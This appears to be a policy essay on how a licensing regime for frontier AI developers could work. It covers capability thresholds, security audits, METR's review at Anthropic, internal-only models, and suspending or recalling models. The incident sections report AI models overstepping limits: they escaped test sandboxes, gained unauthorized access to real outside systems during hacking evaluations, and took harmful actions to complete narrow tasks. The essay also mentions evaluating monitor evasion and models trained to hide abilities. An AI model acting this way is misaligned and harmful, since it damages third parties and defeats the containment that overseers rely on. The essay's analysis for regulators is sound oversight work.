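Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them. Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good outputs. A company can change its measured loss by altering its training mix or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement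 learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The capability index is Anthropic's version of a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
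| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The index comes from a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator watching only loss would have seen almost none of the progress in that period. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that.

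Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A regulator could partly fix this by running every model on the same secret collection of text and scoring by character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. The regulator would need access to each model from before reinforcement learning, a version customers normally don't see. It would also need plenty of text. OpenAI admits that its own sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of measurement.

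Even a regulator who could measure a model's loss perfectly could not tell from it which abilities the model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator of radioactive sources, by contrast, can estimate from the isotope and its activity how long someone could hold a capsule before it injured them.

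Testing for dangerous abilities directly avoids that problem, but the tests become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a once-standard exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so models cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

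A workable law could use compute to decide which companies must report, and tests of a model's abilities to decide what further duties they have. Companies can calculate compute before training. The compute threshold would be crude, but a company that crossed it would lose little if its only duty were to submit to the tests. The drawback is that officials would have more discretion, because they would have to keep replacing the tests, and a company planning a model could not be sure which duties would apply to it.

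### Screening a handful of companies

British police oversee more than 470,000 certificate holders, and the FBI has cleared almost 9,000 people for access to select agents. A license for the largest AI developers would cover perhaps half a dozen companies. Officials could spend months on each one instead of relying on a quick test that mostly flags harmless people. But six applicants would be too few to calculate an error rate, and officials would hesitate to refuse any of them because a refusal would reshape the industry.

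Security is the easiest thing to check. Officials could hire specialists to try to copy a dummy file from the servers that hold a model's weights, much as government auditors tried to buy radioactive material. They would also have to test whether a model can escape the systems meant to contain it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

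A safety record is harder to use fairly, because counting incidents against applicants would reward the companies that searched least. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, then a fourth. A regulator would do better to penalize concealment and judge how each company corrected what it found. Pathogen laboratories report hundreds of minor releases a year under a program that rarely shuts laboratories down, which suggests that frequent reporting and enforcement can coexist.

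The pathogen program is the closest model for key staff. The government could check everyone able to copy the weights or switch off monitoring, and require each company to name an official who answers for compliance. Vetting would again face the problem of rare threats, because thousands of employees might need clearance and almost all would be harmless. Limiting access to a few dozen people would probably reduce the risk more than vetting everyone. The government would also have to decide how independent the named official must be. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its founders, so he knows the company well but has a stake in its success.

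A company can pass all these checks and still take dangerous risks because its rivals do. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are "hard to escape", and called for an international organization able to slow development. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. OpenAI and Anthropic would answer that careful companies do more good at the frontier than outside it. But if officials accepted that argument from every applicant, they could license all the competitors without reducing the pressure to take risks.

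### Harm without a malicious holder

Gun licensing assumes that the danger lies mainly in the person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that fit this assumption badly. While being tested for hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. They ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's public models have, as is normal in such tests. The people running the tests were trying to measure a risk, and none of them intended an attack.

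Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a British one partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Screening Anthropic's managers for bad intentions would not have revealed the poor security or the faults in the models.

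In the British case, a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default. A licensing authority that tested models itself could cause the same kind of accident, so it would need to follow the containment rules it set for others.

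These incidents may be rare. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and its earlier search had missed a whole set of tests with internet access. The missing safeguards make the cases less representative of public products, but closer to research inside a company, where staff may run models without safeguards.

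Pathogen rules handle this kind of danger better than gun rules do because they account for accidents by well-meaning scientists. They cover rooms, barriers and procedures as well as people. An AI license could similarly require someone other than the test's designer to confirm that an environment is sealed before a model runs without safeguards. That condition would have directly addressed the faulty connection, but not the model's behavior, which nobody can yet reliably correct.

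### What METR saw inside Anthropic

No government has inspected an AI developer under a licensing law, but METR did something similar at Anthropic by invitation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks there between mid-August and late October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

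METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, computing budgets and staff numbers. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR therefore relied on the company's records, much as a laboratory inspector would if they read the inventory without checking the samples.

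Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from the capability index alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4.

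That spread matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. By Cotra's reading, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If a law required a suspension at the same threshold, a company could argue in court that the interval runs from well below two to well above it, a defense inspectors seldom face when they count radioactive capsules.

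The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Readers still have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

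Anthropic has a serious defense of the redactions. McCandlish acknowledged that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Similarly, a regulator of radioactive sources would not publish a hospital's alarm plans. The weakness in this defense is that the company decided what to withhold, and no public authority has to see it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the withheld material. A licensing law could settle the matter in advance by giving inspectors the full evidence and letting someone other than the company rule on redactions.

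METR still learned more from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report than the public version disclosed. The public version described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

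In an earlier review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but judged that the company's evidence did not establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An auditor who could only pass or fail the company could not have reported both judgments, so a law should let inspectors reject a developer's argument without declaring its model dangerous.

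The labor was modest, at two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Repeating the exercise twice a year at six companies would take about six full-time staff, although METR examined only one kind of risk and skilled evaluators are scarce. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while keeping its power over redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

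A government could test its AI inspectors the way auditors tested the nuclear regulator. It could give them a model trained to hide a dangerous ability and see whether they found it. If they repeatedly failed, there would be little reason to trust any license that relied on their inspections.

### Models used only inside the company

From 1997 until the rules changed after the anthrax letters, American law controlled the transfer of dangerous pathogens but not their possession, so officials had no full list of who held them. A license that applied only when a company released a model would leave a similar gap. The company could use the model privately for months without a license, including to build its successor.

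Companies already have such models. METR's analysis found that a lasting change in the pace of progress at Anthropic looked more likely when the newest unreleased models were included. Mowshowitz argues that the recent improvement could still be described as a single jump based on public models alone. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates very roughly that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. The same model may therefore do more inside the company than outside, much as several small radioactive sources become more dangerous when combined.

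Developers can reasonably object that requiring approval for internal use would put officials in charge of research. A company may produce many versions of a model in training and discard most of them, and waiting weeks for permission to try each one would stop the work. METR recorded the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, and a law could more practically require notice, or an inspection, on that day. Small groups of staff could still experiment with earlier versions, which would leave some risk uncovered but keep the paperwork manageable.

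Inspectors could also monitor the company's activity between models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Tracking computing power is the closest of the three to a physical inventory, since chips and electricity leave records outside the company. The other two measures depend on definitions that each company could write in its own favor. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations check its figures, but the plan is voluntary, so the company can end the arrangement.

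### Stopping training, closing a service and recalling copies

Revoking a gun owner's license achieves little until somebody collects the gun. With an AI developer, officials might want to halt training, close a service, or recover copies of a model that others already have. "Revocation" could refer to any of these, but officials' ability to achieve them differs greatly.

Closing a service is the easiest form of revocation, because the developer of a closed model controls the computers it runs on. The export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline for all customers. Closure also burdens users who have done nothing wrong, including companies that have built products on the model, so a law might require that they get notice except in an emergency. The developer still has the weights, and unless the order covers internal use, its employees can keep using a model that officials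 consider too dangerous for anyone outside the company.

Halting training is technically simple too. According to The Rupture Brief, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. They described a "real competitive cost" but named no outside verifier. A developer can store a half-trained model and resume later, so officials could impose a short suspension without destroying the investment, which makes the threat of suspension more believable.

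Checking compliance is harder. An inspector can see whether a data center is busy, but much of reinforcement learning consists of having a model generate answers, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. A company under a training ban could therefore disguise training as customer use, so inspectors would need access to its software and job records, not just its electricity meter. Opponents of a halt also argue that rivals in countries without one would carry on, which is a good reason to keep suspensions specific and short if no international agreement exists.

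Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them. Officials could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but this would only stop law-abiding users, not anyone with a private copy. Police in Illinois could at least have gone to Gary Martin's home for his handgun, but officials have no list of addresses for the thousands of people who have downloaded a file. Stolen weights can't be reliably recalled either, so security conditions matter even for companies that never publish a model.

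Supporters of open models reply that recalling a model would rarely be worthwhile, because newer models soon make it unremarkable. This argument is weaker for models that can help with biological weapons, which defenders cannot counter quickly. A regulator has to decide whether to allow such a model before it is published, because revoking the developer's license afterward would only punish the developer.

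### Suspending a company the government needs

The CDC suspended the Army's pathogen institute in 2019, so officials will sometimes act against an organization the government relies on. A leading AI developer could be harder to suspend, because many agencies might use its models and few other companies could supply substitutes.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the Defense Department was willing to act against an AI supplier it still used. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a supply-chain risk. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But the department objected to the limits Anthropic put on its model, so the case reveals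 little about whether it would give up a useful model that a safety regulator considered dangerous.

Officials may also disagree. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would issue emergency orders and could expect objections from any department that depended on the model. One compromise is to exempt essential users from a suspension, as Commerce did in June when it restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations first. That protects hospitals and network defenders, but it could also exempt the military uses where a failure would do the most damage.

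Agencies could reduce their dependence on a single supplier by keeping a second company's model ready for important work. The regulator could then suspend one supplier without shutting down the agency. Keeping a backup costs money, and it wouldn't help if both models had the same fault, which is plausible because the leading developers use similar methods.

A government could also misuse the power to suspend. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not bar military contractors from unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In separate proceedings in September, the federal appeals court in Washington found "ample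 support" for the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judges already disagree this much about an existing power, so a vague ground for suspending an AI license would lead to similar disputes. A department in a contract dispute could cite national security to threaten the company's whole business, whereas the supply-chain label threatened only part of it. Congress could limit the grounds to specific failures of safety or security and require the regulator to show its evidence to a judge within days. Classified evidence would complicate that hearing, but federal judges already review such material in private.
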